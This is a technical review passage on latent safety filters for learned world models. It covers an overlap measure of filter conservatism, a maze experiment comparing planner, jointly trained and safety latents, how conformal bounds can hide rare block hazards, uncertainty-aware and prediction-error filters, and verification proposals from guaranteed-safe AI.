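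### Measuring overlap from recorded data

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state, which is rarely available outside a simulator. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a measure, the overlap, that needs only recorded transitions labelled as safe or hazardous. Two recorded latents are almost never identical, so the method groups transitions with similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous transition.

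A filter that makes one decision per cell can catch every recorded hazard only by blocking every cell that contains one. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that the filter can block while catching every recorded hazard. This share depends on cell size and would be zero if every transition had its own cell, so comparisons between encoders need the same number of cells.

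The researchers compared three latents in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball towards a goal. Each episode has a block in a random place. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball touch a wall or the block, either immediately or while the ball brakes afterwards.

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
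- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model with an added loss for predicting the safety label.
- The safety latent comes from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

Each filter used a classifier trained on its latent and a conformal threshold with a 2% target. The classifiers could make different decisions within a cell, so the overlap was not a strict lower limit for them.

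| Measure | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, 100 latent clusters | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions blocked | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| All hazards allowed | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Block hazards allowed | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The scene pairs show which information the latents omit. The two scenes in each of the 600 pairs have the same ball, motion and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is hazardous in only one scene. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the hazardous scene and allows it in the safe one. With the planner latent, the filter separated none of the pairs. It rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116.

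The planner latent had therefore lost a block that was plainly visible, even though its training included endpoint inverse dynamics, the loss that had preserved unstable modes in other experiments. This is probably because the ball's position and velocity already provide most of the information needed to recover the actions. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped only slightly. The experiments used a single weight for the label loss and trained each world model once, so a different setting might retain more.

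Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the filter on the safety latent, the planner reached the same share of goals, and these contacts fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts, but stopped the ball before it reached most goals.

Using 200 latent clusters instead of 100 changed the overlaps to 0.84–0.86, 0.78–0.81 and 0.37, but the safety latent kept its advantage. The shares of blocked actions also depend on the classifiers. A classifier trained on the full true state blocked 26% of safe actions, more than the one trained on the safety latent, so these shares are not the best possible with each representation.

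### Why an overall bound can hide one kind of hazard

All three filters allowed about 2% of hazards, in line with the conformal target. But the filter on the planner latent allowed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The conformal bound permits this because it applies only to the average over all hazards.

If a tenth of all hazards involve the block, and a filter allows 15% of those and 0.5% of the rest, it allows 1.95% of all hazards (0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 0.5%), which meets the target. A filter could even allow every hazard involving the block and still meet the target, if those were only 2% of all hazards and it caught all the others.

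Calibrating separately for each kind of hazard would expose this problem, but it would require labels for each kind and, with a 2% target, at least 49 calibration cases of each. It also would not add the missing information to the latent, so a filter using the planner latent could catch more block hazards only by rejecting more safe actions that look the same in that latent.

The bound also assumes that future hazards resemble those used for calibration. In the maze, the calibration hazards came from random actions, but the filter was meant to check a planner's actions. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work.

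### Filters that respond to uncertainty

World models can also be wrong about situations missing from their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that never entered a certain failure region in the training data. The world model predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe if it drove into that region.

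The UNISafe filter trains several networks to predict the next latent and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a calibrated threshold, UNISafe treats the transition as a failure when learning the value function. Checking only whether the predicted latent is unusual works less well, because the imagined safe outcome has an ordinary latent. In the car experiment, a filter based on that check recognised 56% of unsafe states, compared with 95% for UNISafe.

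In a simulated task where a robot removes a block from a stack, UNISafe had a failure rate of 20%, compared with 30% for an ordinary latent filter. However, it left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1% for the ordinary filter. Seo and colleagues warn that a prediction can be wrong even in a situation that resembles the training data.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated such a case with a car that moved 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch as it had in training. UNISafe's networks kept agreeing until the car collided. Another filter, ACoFi, compares its value estimates with their training targets. It also reacted too late, because both came from the same incorrect model.

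Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. Recent errors set a radius around the next predicted latent, and the filter uses the lowest value it finds within that radius, so larger errors make it intervene earlier. In a test with delayed observations, where a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. However, the filter adjusts only after errors occur, and its formal guarantee limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often the robot fails.

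None of these signals would help in the two-coordinate system of Mootz and colleagues, because the prediction error is zero and networks that have learned the exact latent model make the same predictions. If a filter becomes less conservative when predictions are accurate, lost information could even make the filter appear more reliable.

### Proving safety relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems mathematical safety guarantees by combining three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so they require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to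 overestimate the possible effects.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a research agenda for verifying world models while agents are still learning them. It describes a compressed representation as a contract between the model and the environment, and calls for continually measuring how well the two agree. In one example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified, because the training data does not show the forklifts that use it.

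The link between these proposals and collapse is an inference, and it matters only if the world model uses a learned latent. In the two-coordinate system with u = 0, a verifier could correctly prove that the latent barrier 1 − z never becomes negative, yet the real system could still become unsafe. A more rigorous proof would not fix this, because the model fails the requirement to cover every relevant effect.

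The verifier could restore safety by overestimating the possible effects, treating a latent as unsafe whenever its fiber contains an unsafe state. In the two-coordinate system, however, every fiber contains an unsafe state, so the verifier could not certify any latent as safe.

The measure of agreement with the environment also matters. Delgrange discusses bisimulation metrics, which compare rewards as well as transitions but, as with DeepMDP, a constant encoder could score well on both when rewards or hazards are rare. Checking whether the data covers a situation, as in the forklift example, would not be enough either, because the planner's encoder discarded the block even though it appeared in every episode of the maze data.
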